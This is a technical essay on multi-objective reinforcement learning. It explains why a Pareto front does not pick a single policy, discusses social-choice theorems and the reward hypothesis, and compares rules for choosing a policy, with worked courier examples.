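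Results can also depend heavily on the training seed. In Röpke and colleagues' Deep Sea Treasure test, envelope Q-learning had an average error of 28.6 with a spread of 46.77 over five runs, so a single run is very weak evidence of how well the method performs. Pooling the runs into one front would hide this variation by showing only the best parts of each. Computing a front for every seed and reporting how much they vary is safer.

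Weight-conditioned networks tend to be undertrained at the ends of the front, where one source gets nearly all the weight. If the designer draws the weights uniformly, a given source gets more than 95% of the total weight in 5% of draws when there are two sources, in 0.25% when there are three, and in about one in 3.2 million when there are six. Kubo and colleagues also keep every weight above a small minimum, which excludes the very ends. To check for undertraining, the designer can train a separate agent on each reward alone. If one of these agents earns clearly more from its source than any policy on the computed front does, that end of the front needs more training.

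The estimated return vectors may be wrong. An agent that discards dominated vectors tends to keep the ones it has overestimated, and these can displace accurate ones. Errors are especially likely when a network evaluates actions unlike those it was trained on. In Thakar and colleagues' method, for instance, the network that predicts speed is trained on the fast specialist's runs, so it may be unreliable on the energy-saving specialist's runs. They therefore train a predictor of every reward on each specialist's data.

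This problem appears as a gap between the return the agent predicts and the return it earns. Van Moffaert and Nowé checked for it by running the policy for each stored vector and averaging the results. On a task with random movements, the average for one vector came steadily closer to the prediction over 100 runs. A designer should draw the front and calculate its hypervolume from returns that policies have earned, because overestimated vectors can have a larger hypervolume than the true front.

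## Why the Pareto front does not pick a single policy

Computing a Pareto front produces a list of policies, and somebody still has to choose one. If the courier can take route F as well as A to D, the list is A, B and F, with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). None of the three dominates another. More computation won't help, because the designer already knows what every route gives each client.

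### The missing exchange rate

If we switch from F to A, Client 1 gains four units and Client 2 loses six. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how many of Client 2's units one of Client 1's is worth. Someone who values it at more than 1.5 should choose A, someone who values it at less than about 0.67 should choose B, and anyone in between should choose F.

The rewards don't determine this rate. Suppose Client 1 is a hospital waiting for blood, Client 2 is a shop waiting for stationery, and each scores the routes from 0 to 10 by its own standards. Most people would choose A, but most would choose B if the hospital and the shop swapped places. The table of returns is identical in both cases, so any calculation that uses only the table gives the same answer in both.

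Larger numbers would have worked for the hospital, but someone would still have to set the exchange rate by deciding how much larger to make them.

Adding the rewards together doesn't avoid the question, because a plain sum sets the rate at one. Multiplying all of Client 1's rewards by a positive number leaves Client 1's own ranking of the routes unchanged, but it can change which route has the highest total:

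| Client 1's rewards multiplied by | Total for A | Total for B | Total for F | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 9 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | F |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 18 | A |

Client 1's choices can't reveal which row is right. This follows from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms (listed below), the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, but that function is unique only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. We can therefore offer Client 1 gambles to find out that F lies six tenths of the way from B to A, but not whether the distance from B to A matters more to Client 1 than to Client 2.

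This problem has long been known in reinforcement learning. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton imagines a home entertainment system that picks television programmes and that each resident can reward using a dial. A resident who gives rewards twice as large as another's should not get twice the control. Residents who know they are training the system will also try to steer it with their rewards.

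Reward scale also affects programmers who want to reuse each other's work. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) simulated a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. A separate module learned each task, and the agent chose its actions by adding the modules' estimated returns. They then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as might happen if a different programmer had written it. This did not change which actions were best for that module alone, but the agent's overall score settled at a lower level.

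Even when every reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, someone still has to choose how much each counts relative to the others. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains a language model to search for information, with one reward for the answer and another for progress in retrieving useful material. Both run from 0 to 1, but the retrieval reward is multiplied by 0.25 so that a completely right answer always outranks a completely wrong one. With this coefficient, an answer that scores 0.5 after perfect retrieval ties with one that scores 0.75 after useless retrieval. The researchers tried several coefficients on 3,840 saved runs and counted how often each one reversed the order of two runs with different answer scores. This count can show that a coefficient has a large effect, but not which reversals are mistakes.

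### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the theorem for a finite set of outcomes and all lotteries over them. It has three explicit premises:

1. Each individual $i$ ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function $U_i$.
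2. The group ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function $U_G$.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is known as *Pareto indifference*.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery, which the principals in *Servant of Many Masters* do not. It follows that, for some weights $w_i$ and some constant $b$,

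$$U_G = \sum_i w_i U_i + b$$

Each lottery has a vector of expected utilities, one for each individual. By the third premise, two lotteries with the same vector are equally good for the group, so the group's expected utility depends only on the vector. By the first two premises, if a lottery gives one option with probability $p$ and another otherwise, its vector and its group utility are both averages of the two options' values, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. A function that preserves these averages is linear, apart from a constant.

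Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. A group that always wanted the opposite of what Client 1 wanted would satisfy this condition. To get positive weights, we must also require that the group prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

With positive weights, the theorem rules out some tempting choices. If the returns from routes A to D are the clients' utilities, the group can't prefer C to a fair coin toss between A and B, because both clients expect more from the toss. If the group regards A and B as equally good, it also can't prefer tossing a coin to choosing one of them, because the toss has the average of their values, which is the same as the value of either. Someone who thinks that a fair chance has value in itself will find this second result hard to accept, and should reject the premise that the group maximises expected utility.

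However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Every set of positive weights satisfies all the premises, so A, B and F remain possible choices. Even "equal weights" has no clear meaning until someone fixes the units, because doubling $U_1$ and halving $w_1$ leaves the group's preferences unchanged.

### When the sources supply only rankings

Harsanyi's theorem needs numerical utilities, but some sources only rank the options. For example, people who help train chatbots often only indicate which of two answers they prefer. Rankings alone don't show whether route F gives both clients 9 or gives both 1, because in either case Client 1 ranks the routes A, F, B and Client 2 ranks them B, F, A.

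Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow to this kind of training. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule, for a finite group of at least two people, meets all of these conditions:

- **Universality.** The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
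- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- **Independence.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.
- **Coherence.** The group ranking is complete and transitive, so it covers every pair and never goes round in a circle.
- **No dictator.** There is no individual whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

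Majority voting on each pair fails the coherence condition. In an example of Mishra's, 30% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, another 45% rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by 55 to 45, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 70 to 30. Choosing the answer with the most first places selects Y, while eliminating Z and holding a run-off selects X. (Mishra's text swaps these last two results.)

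*The Nash Arbitration Scheme*, a teaching page from the Kellogg School of Management, gives a version that replaces unanimity with two other conditions but still results in a dictator. The group must be able to put any option on top, and moving an option up in someone's ranking must never lower it in the group's.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, used Arrow's theorem to argue that an ideal arbitrator within a single agent is impossible. In their setting, each module of the agent pursues its own goal, and the arbitrator turns the modules' preferences into one action. As Simpkins and Isbell explain the result, an ideal arbitrator would satisfy universality, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, and rescaling any module's values would not change its choices. No arbitrator can meet all these conditions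 if there are three or more actions.

The theorem about rankings applies even though modules supply numbers, because independence and insensitivity to scale together leave only the order of each module's values. When comparing two actions, the arbitrator may use only the modules' values for those two. If it must also ignore any change of units or zero point, a module that values the actions at 10 and 9 has to count the same as one that values them at 10 and 0.

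Simpkins and Isbell mention only multiplication, but the zero point also matters. If all values are positive and each module's zero is meaningful, an arbitrator can multiply the modules' values together and rank actions by the product. Rescaling a module then multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, and the other conditions hold too. This doesn't work if a module's values can be negative, as they can for a rabbit that loses a point whenever it meets the wolf.

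Every way around the theorem gives up one of its conditions:

| Way out | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow one source | No dictator | Client 1 decides, so the courier takes A |
| Give points for each place in a ranking | Independence | A, B and F tie when they are the only routes, but F wins if C and D are added |
| Allow only certain patterns of preference | Universality | Three clients each want a delivery close to their favourite hour, and majority voting selects the middle one |
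| Leave some pairs unranked | A complete ranking | Pareto dominance puts F above C but doesn't rank A, B and F |
| Compare returns in a common unit | Reliance on rankings alone | One unit counts the same for either client, so the courier takes F |

Pareto dominance meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness. Meeting the other conditions makes it uncontroversial, but because it does not rank every pair of policies, it leaves the designer with a list of policies to choose from.

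Bhat and colleagues proposed a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides between the others. Simpkins and Isbell built one by training an arbitrator to choose which module controls the rabbit at each step. The arbitrator does not use the size of the modules' values, and multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 did not harm its performance. It learns from a separate reward that the programmer writes, which gives 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. The programmer therefore still sets an exchange rate, in which a meal is worth two safe steps. Simpkins and Isbell also scored the agents by this reward, which gave the arbitrator an advantage over the agent that added the modules' values.

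An arbitrator of this kind can also miss good compromises. It always takes the action that one of the modules ranks highest, so in the courier's one-trip problem it could choose A or B but never F.

Shelton instead tries to give the sources equal influence. Each source has the same total number of votes to spread over different situations, and the algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no source would gain by voting differently. In one simulated test, two loops meet at a fork, and each source rewards the agent for going round a different loop. An agent that maximises the sum of the rewards has no reason to switch loops, while Shelton's agent chooses at random each time it reaches the fork. But equal influence can give every source less than another policy would. If each of the courier's clients votes for the route that maximises its own expected return, Client 1 votes for A and Client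 2 for B. Each then gets 5 on average, but F would give both 6.

Auctions are a more recent approach. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) gives each objective its own selfish policy and lets the policies bid for control. The bids need a common unit so that they can be compared. The paper considers objectives of the same type, such as reaching different sets of states, so the probability of success is an obvious unit. Using it still assumes that every objective is equally important.

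### The dispute over a single reward

If choosing a policy requires an exchange rate between the rewards anyway, one might fix the rate at the start, combine the rewards into one number and skip computing the front. Researchers disagree about whether this loses anything.

In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. They define reward as a single number at each step, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They consider multi-objective learning a special case, and argue that solutions to special cases don't usually generalise.

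*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. Both sides have a point. A method for vectors also covers single rewards, but a vector of rewards doesn't determine what an agent should do until someone adds a rule for trading them off.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that weighted sums miss some points on the front and can't represent a strict order of priority. The first objection matters only if the agent can't choose at random, since otherwise every point on the front is supported. The second is correct about ranking all the options, but less so about choosing the best one. If the courier puts Client 1 first and considers Client 2 only to break ties, it chooses E when E is available, as it would under any weighted sum with positive weights. In general, a large enough weight on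 the first reward selects the same policies as strict priority, because the attainable set has finitely many corners. But no weight reproduces the whole ranking. Strict priority ranks (5.001, 0) above (5, 10), while a weighted sum that counts Client 1's returns a thousand times as much scores them 5,001 and 5,010. A larger weight would rank this pair correctly but fail on another pair in which Client 1's returns are closer together.

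Some of Vamplew and colleagues' evidence is biological. Animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst, pain and other needs, and even salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from digestion and detectors in the blood. They conclude that a single signal couldn't combine pain, which calls for an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. This is good evidence about how animals work, but the conclusion seems too strong. A single reward that depends on the state of the body could give more weight to pain at one moment and to hunger at another.

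In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories (sequences of observations and actions). They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms, the first four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

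| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Pareto dominance, which doesn't rank A and B |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle | Majority voting on each pair of answers in Mishra's example |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Maximising the lower of the two clients' expected returns: A and B tie at 0, but a coin toss between them scores 5 |
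| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Strict priority for Client 1: E beats A and A beats D, but no lottery between E and D is exactly as good as A |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor for that step | Adding up the returns of two sources that discount at different rates |

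If all five hold, there is a utility function $u$ with

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$, $r(t)$ is the reward for step $t$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. This form covers discounted rewards, average rewards and tasks that end.

The fifth axiom is needed only because the reward depends on a single step. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough, since the reward for each step can be the change in utility it brings. But an agent might then have to remember its whole history, which may be impossible in practice.

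Bowling and colleagues present this as neither a proof nor a refutation of the reward hypothesis. The question becomes whether the axioms hold, and with several reward sources, completeness is the most questionable of them. Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If A and B were equally good, a slightly better version of A that returned (10.1, 0.1) would have to be better than B, but dominance still doesn't rank it against B. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values, and should be aware of what this excludes. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness, but an agent with incomplete preferences would still have options it can't rank.

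The result also depends on treating goals as preferences over histories. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) lists the study of other assumptions about what goals mean as future work.

### Which rankings a single reward can reproduce

A stronger attack came from a workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, which they developed into *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Their main theorem on multiple objectives concerns rules that rank all policies by their return vectors. Suppose a single reward $R$ that depends only on the current state and action produces the same ranking of policies as such a rule. Then there are weights $w_i$ for which the following reward also produces it:

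$$R'(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$$

So a single reward of this kind can reproduce a multi-objective ranking only if a weighted sum of the rewards gives the same ranking. Any weighted-sum ranking can be reproduced, because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a single reward.

The proof relies on every return being linear in the occupancy measure. If the ranking depends only on the sources' returns, any change to the occupancy measure that preserves all of those returns must also preserve the return from $R$. By linearity, the return from $R$ is therefore a weighted sum of the sources' returns, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

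This resembles Harsanyi's theorem, with the single reward corresponding to the group's utility. But Harsanyi's premises cover every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. A decision process may have infinitely many possible runs, and the agent can produce only the lotteries that some policy generates. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't hold in general under those conditions, so Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof.

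The theorem excludes most rules people might want to use. One such rule ranks policies by how many clients get at least 5 on average. A and B each satisfy one client, and a fair coin toss between them satisfies both. A weighted sum that ranked A and B equally would also rank the toss equal to them, so no single reward gives this ranking. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for maximising the lowest return, for strict priority, and for maximising one return once another has reached a threshold. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as maximising the lowest return when the same source has the lowest return under every policy.

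This is because the policy that maximises the lowest return may have to randomise. For routes A and B alone, only the fair coin toss gives both clients 5. A single reward can never make such a policy the only optimal one, because some deterministic policy always does equally well. The paper's suggested intuition is instead that an agent maximising the lowest return may need to remember how much each source has already received, while a single reward never requires memory. That is true if the agent can't randomise, but the theorem allows random policies, and memory then adds nothing to the attainable returns, so it can't explain the result.

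### Rankings, choices and timing

Skalse and Abate point out an important limit of their theorem. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some single reward. One such reward is 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. A reward like this could train the courier to take C, which no weighted sum of the clients' rewards selects, or even D, which is dominated.

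The theorem therefore shows that a single reward can't express the whole ranking, but not that an agent with one must behave badly. Skalse and Abate stress that the ranking still matters when training stops short of the best policy. The reward that makes C optimal gives A, B and D the same score of −1, so an agent that hasn't learned to take C has no incentive to choose A or B over D.

This reward also requires the designer to know in advance that C is the right choice. Much of the practical disagreement is about when to make that choice. A designer who combines the rewards before training has to set the exchange rate without seeing what policy it will produce. Computing the front first lets the designer compare the options before deciding. This takes more computation and still requires a judgement, but choosing between (10, 0) and (6, 6) is often easier than naming an exchange rate in the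 abstract.

In the first approach, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, an engineer usually guesses a reward, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour and adjusts the reward until the result seems acceptable. They object that this tests only a few of the possible trade-offs, and that the effects of changing the reward are hard to predict. Doubling the reward for a power station's output, for instance, may not double the output. Engineers also have to guess the preferences of others, such as the government responsible for a reservoir.

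In one case, researchers trained a controller for a wet clutch, a device that connects an engine to its load, using a single reward that implicitly combined speed and smoothness. The results were acceptable, but a later study tried several trade-offs between the two objectives and found better policies.

Keeping the rewards separate also makes an agent's decisions easier to question. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. If it has learned only one combined value, it can report only that swerving would have lowered this value by 3.451, which explains little. With separate values, it might report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog 0.5% more likely. The owner can then check whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, or estimated it correctly but gave it too much weight.

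## Rules for choosing one policy from the front

A designer who wants one policy needs a rule for choosing it from the Pareto front. Each rule below sets, explicitly or implicitly, how much of one reward to give up for more of another, and each requires the designer to know something different.

The examples use routes A to D and let the courier choose among them at random, so the front is the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If the designer forbids random choices, several of the rules lead to C instead.

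### Weights, limits and priorities

The weighted sum is the simplest rule:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$$

A weighted sum assumes a constant exchange rate between rewards. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a unit for Client 1 is worth 1.5 units for Client 2, however much Client 2 already has. Hayes and colleagues give a case where this is right, in which the rewards are quantities of goods traded on an open market and the weights are their prices.

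For the courier, equal weights leave every point on the front tied, and any other weights select A or B. Weighting therefore typically fails by neglecting one source. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) imagine a logistics company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. Service gets worse in some places, so the engineers raise the weights on those places, and then service gets worse in others.

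A designer can instead set a limit for one source and maximise the other:

$$\max_\pi J_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_2(\pi) \ge c$$

With $c = 3$, the answer is (7, 3), which means choosing A on 70% of trips. This rule suits a designer who knows how much is enough for Client 2 and doesn't care what Client 2 gets beyond that. It fails if no policy can meet the limit (none gives both clients 6) or if meeting it takes more from Client 1 than the designer realised. Here Client 1 loses one unit for each extra unit Client 2 gets. Solving the linear program also gives this rate, which is worth checking.

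The limit also applies only to the average. At (7, 3), Client 2 gets nothing on 70% of trips. If Client 2 must get at least 3 on every trip, the courier can't use A, and the best policy for Client 1 is to choose C every time, which reduces Client 1's return from 7 to 4.

Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, puts one source first. If the designer can accept a loss of $\delta$ for Client 1, the rule is

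$$\max_\pi J_2(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_1(\pi) \ge J_1^* - \delta$$

With $\delta = 0$ the courier always takes A, which gives (10, 0). Giving up one unit of Client 1's return gives (9, 1). Under this rule, no gain for Client 2, however large, can make up for a further loss to Client 1. Without slack, Client 2's return affects the choice only when several policies tie exactly for Client 1. Exact ties are rare among returns estimated from experience, so in practice a lower-priority source may have no influence.

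The right order of priority may also change during a task. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describe a car that puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in busy streets and smooth surfaces first near construction. They compute one policy for each order and use each where it applies. But the combined policy can trap the car in a loop, because one policy may send it into an area where another sends it back. Their algorithm looks for states from which the car can never reach its destination. It then replans, starting with the least important context and changing the more important ones only when necessary.

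### Distance from the ideal point

Another approach is to get as close as possible to the ideal point:

$$\min_\pi \Big(\sum_i \big(w_i\,\big|J_i^* - J_i(\pi)\big|\big)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the weighted sum again. As $p$ grows, large shortfalls count for more, and in the limit only the largest weighted shortfall matters:

$$\min_\pi \max_i\, w_i\big(J_i^* - J_i(\pi)\big)$$

This limiting case is the Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) rule. With equal weights it gives the courier (5, 5). If the courier can't choose at random, the rule gives C, whose largest shortfall is 6, compared with 10 for A and B.

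The rule can therefore reach unsupported points. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on Deep Sea Treasure, varying the weights for each. The weighted sum reached an average hypervolume of 762, which is what the two end policies cover by themselves, and the Chebyshev rule reached 938. (Their agent applied the rule in each state to future returns only, so its policies weren't necessarily the closest to the ideal point overall.)

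The rule assumes that a unit of weighted shortfall matters equally for every source. It also assumes that shortfall should be measured from the ideal point, which is questionable because no policy can reach that point. Suppose a new route scores 12 for Client 1 and −100 for Client 2. No one would take it, but it moves the ideal point from (10, 10) to (12, 10), which changes the courier's choice from (5, 5) to (6, 4).

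Minimising the largest shortfall can also produce ties. Outcomes of (4, 4) and (4, 6), for example, have the same largest shortfall, although the second dominates the first. Qiu and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if it is the only one that minimises the largest weighted shortfall, but tied policies may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. Choosing the tied policy with the highest sum of returns fixes this.

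Neural networks have trouble with the maximum in the formula. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, explain that only the worst-off source affects each update, so the direction of learning jumps whenever a different source becomes the worst off. Like Kubo and colleagues, they replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. Theirs is

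$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,(J_i^* - J_i(\pi))}{\mu}\Big)$$

A small $\mu$ stays close to the original rule, and a large $\mu$ behaves like a weighted sum. The algorithm lowers $\mu$ as training goes on but raises it again when the sources' gradients conflict.

### Maximin, the Nash product and the Gini rule

The next three rules treat the reward sources as if they were people with equal claims. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists all three as popular measures of fairness.

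Maximin maximises the return of whoever is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi)$$

For the courier, the rule gives (5, 5), or C if random choices are not allowed. The rule assumes that the designer can compare the clients' returns directly and that no gain to a better-off client can justify a loss to the worst-off one.

Maximin can also waste returns, because it doesn't distinguish (4, 4) from (4, 9). *Leximin* avoids this by maximising the lowest return, then the second lowest, and so on. A more serious problem remains under both rules, because a source whose returns are always low can determine the choice. Suppose a third client gets 0.1 from route D and nothing from the other routes. The courier then always takes D, which gives the third client 0.1 but lowers the first two clients' returns from 5 to 3 each.

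The Nash product multiplies the returns, measured from a zero point $d_i$ for each source:

$$\max_\pi \prod_i \big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big)$$

With $d = (0, 0)$, the courier's answer is again (5, 5), where the product is 25. If random choices are not allowed, the answer is C, where the product is 16. The rule comes from John Nash's solution to the problem of how two people should divide the gains from a deal. It depends on percentage changes, so near the best policy, giving one client 1% more and the other 1% less leaves the product almost the same. The designer therefore needs a meaningful zero for each source but no common unit.

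A drawback of the Nash product is that it gives a trivial interest as much weight as a vital one, since only percentage changes matter. With the third client from the last example, it sends the courier along D on five trips out of six, which is hardly better than maximin.

Fan and colleagues point out that the average, the Nash product and maximin belong to one family, the generalised means:

$$M_p(\mathbf{J}) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

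Setting $p = 1$ gives the average. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the $n$th root of the product, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest return. A designer can choose a value of $p$ in between to set how much inequality matters.

The generalised Gini rule sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $J_{(1)} \le \dots \le J_{(n)}$, and gives the lower ones more weight:

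$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_{(i)}(\pi), \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

With a weight of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher, the even mix scores 5, C scores 4 and A scores 3.3. Swapping the two clients' returns leaves the score unchanged, because the weights depend only on rank. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, list this as one of three properties that make the rule fair. The other two are that the rule never prefers a dominated policy, and that moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one always raises the score, provided the first person doesn't end up with less than the second. The rule approaches the plain sum as the weights become equal, and maximin as all the weight shifts to the lowest return.

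Someone still has to choose the weights, and they affect which policy is selected. If the courier does not choose at random, it takes C when the weight on the higher return is below 0.4, and A or B otherwise.

*Lorenz dominance*, which Hayes and colleagues describe as a loose condition for fairness, can narrow the choice without weights. It sorts each policy's returns, smallest first, and compares their running totals. The even mix has running totals of (5, 10), A has (0, 10) and (7, 3) has (3, 10), so the even mix dominates every other point on the line. But C has (4, 8), which neither dominates A nor is dominated by it, so without random mixing the designer still has to choose.

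Choosing a fairer policy usually lowers the total reward. Siddique and colleagues trained agents to protect sea otters and the abalone they eat. Three standard training methods produced more animals in total, but the versions that used the Gini rule kept the two species' densities closer together and raised the lower one. Waiting times on four roads at a junction showed the same trade-off.

### Tripling one client's rewards

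Suppose Client 2 switches to a smaller unit, which triples all of that client's rewards. The routes and everyone's preferences stay the same, but the front now runs from (10, 0) to (0, 30).

| Rule | Choice without chance | Share of trips on A | Share on A after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | A or B | any | 0% |
| At least 3 for Client 2 | C | 70% | 90% |
| Strict priority for Client 1 | A | 100% | 100% |
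| The same, giving up one unit | A | 90% | 90% |
| Smallest largest shortfall | C | 50% | 25% |
| Maximin | C | 50% | 75% |
| Nash product from (0, 0) | C | 50% | 50% |
| Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | C | 50% | 0% |
| Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | C | 50% | 75% |

The equal-weight sum, which gave A and B the same score before, now picks B. Under maximin, the courier takes A more often because Client 2 seems better off than before and needs less help. The Chebyshev rule has the opposite effect because Client 2 seems to have more to lose. The Gini rule moves to B unless it gives the lower return more than three times the weight of the higher one.

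A client who can choose its reward values has a reason to exaggerate them under the sum rule and understate them under maximin. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) finds a similar difference among groups of agents that adjust to one another. Doubling an agent's rewards doubles its contribution when the outcome depends on the size of the rewards, but the contribution stays bounded when the outcome depends only on comparisons between them.

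The limit of 3 is a milder case. The designer only has to convert it to 9, and the courier is back at 70%.

A designer can keep changes of unit from affecting any of these rules by rescaling each source so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. Alamdari and colleagues use this scale to compare policies. Rescaling assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone, which would be wrong for the hospital waiting for blood and the shop waiting for stationery. If the agent has to estimate the worst and best returns while it learns, the scale shifts during training. Murillo-González and colleagues, for example, use the lowest and highest returns the agent has seen so far.

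### What justifies the zero point

Changing the units of a reward doesn't affect which policy maximises the Nash product, but changing its zero point can. In Nash's bargaining problem, the zero point is what each person gets if they fail to agree. If both clients get nothing when the courier stays at home, (0, 0) is a good zero point. But if Client 2 could hire someone else and get 4, the zero point should be (0, 4). The courier then maximises $J_1(J_2 - 4)$, which gives (3, 7).

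Using each source's worst possible return as its zero needs no facts about bargaining, and in the four-route problem it happens to give (0, 0). But terrible options can then change the choice, even if nobody would take them. Suppose we add a route that gives Client 1 nothing and Client 2 −10. Client 2's zero drops to −10, the product becomes $J_1(J_2 + 10)$, and the best policy moves from the even mix all the way to A, which leaves Client 2 with nothing.

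A zero point can also shift by accident. Potential-based shaping, which leaves each source's ranking of policies unchanged, can lower all of Client 1's returns by 2. If the designer forgets to lower Client 1's zero point to match, then under the Nash product the courier travels along A on 60% of trips instead of 50%. The same change occurs under maximin, because it also depends on the zero points.

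When rewards are penalties, both returns can be negative. Their product is then positive and grows as the returns get worse, so before using it to choose a policy, the designer must find a zero point that some policy exceeds for every source.

### One trip or many

A policy that uses chance has an average return vector, but each episode, or single run of the task, has its own. There are two ways to apply a scoring function $u$, such as the product. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the return vector of one episode, they are

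$$u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\big) \quad \text{(average first)} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big] \quad \text{(episode first)}$$

The scalarised expected return applies the rule to the average returns, whereas the expected scalarised return applies it to each episode's returns and then averages the scores. The two agree for weighted sums but can differ widely for other rules. For example, tossing a coin to choose between routes A and B gives average returns of (5, 5), so under the product rule the scalarised expected return is 25. But every trip gives one client nothing, so every trip's product is 0 and the expected scalarised return is also 0. Route C scores 16 on both measures, so it beats the coin toss only on the second.

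Hayes and colleagues suggest asking how people will use the policy. In their example, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late arrivals with early ones, so the average matters. A commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival needs each journey to go well, and a patient may have only one treatment. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, by Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, adds rescue robots and government budgets, where the outcome also depends on a single run.

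Suppose the courier tosses a coin before each of $n$ trips to choose between A and B, and we multiply the two clients' averages over those trips. The expected product is $25(1 - 1/n)$, which is 0 for one trip, 12.5 for two and 16.7 for three, so the toss beats C from the third trip on. Alternating between A and B does better still, because it gives exactly 25 after any even number of trips.

Episode-first scoring also depends on which formula we use, even among formulas that agree when we average returns first. The product, its square root and its logarithm all rank average return vectors in the same order. But if we average the square root over episodes, the toss needs four trips to beat C. If we average the logarithm, the toss never beats C, because there is always some chance that one client gets nothing on every trip, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

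The disagreement about a single trip is partly about what fairness means. The coin toss gives both clients the same chance, but it leaves one with 10 and the other with nothing. Average-first scoring measures only fairness before the toss, while episode-first scoring measures only fairness after it. If A and B are the only routes, A, B and the toss all score 0 under episode-first scoring, which therefore gives no reason to toss the coin instead of favouring Client 1, though many people would think the courier should toss it. A designer who cares about both kinds of fairness can score episodes first and use averages to break ties, which selects C if it is available and the coin toss if it isn't.

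The Nash product is much easier to maximise when it is calculated from average returns than when it is calculated for each episode. With a known model, using average returns gives a concave maximisation over the occupancy polytope, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Fan and colleagues prove that the episode-by-episode version is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best score in every case. Their proof uses a task already known to be hard, in which the agent hands out items one at a time to people who value them differently.

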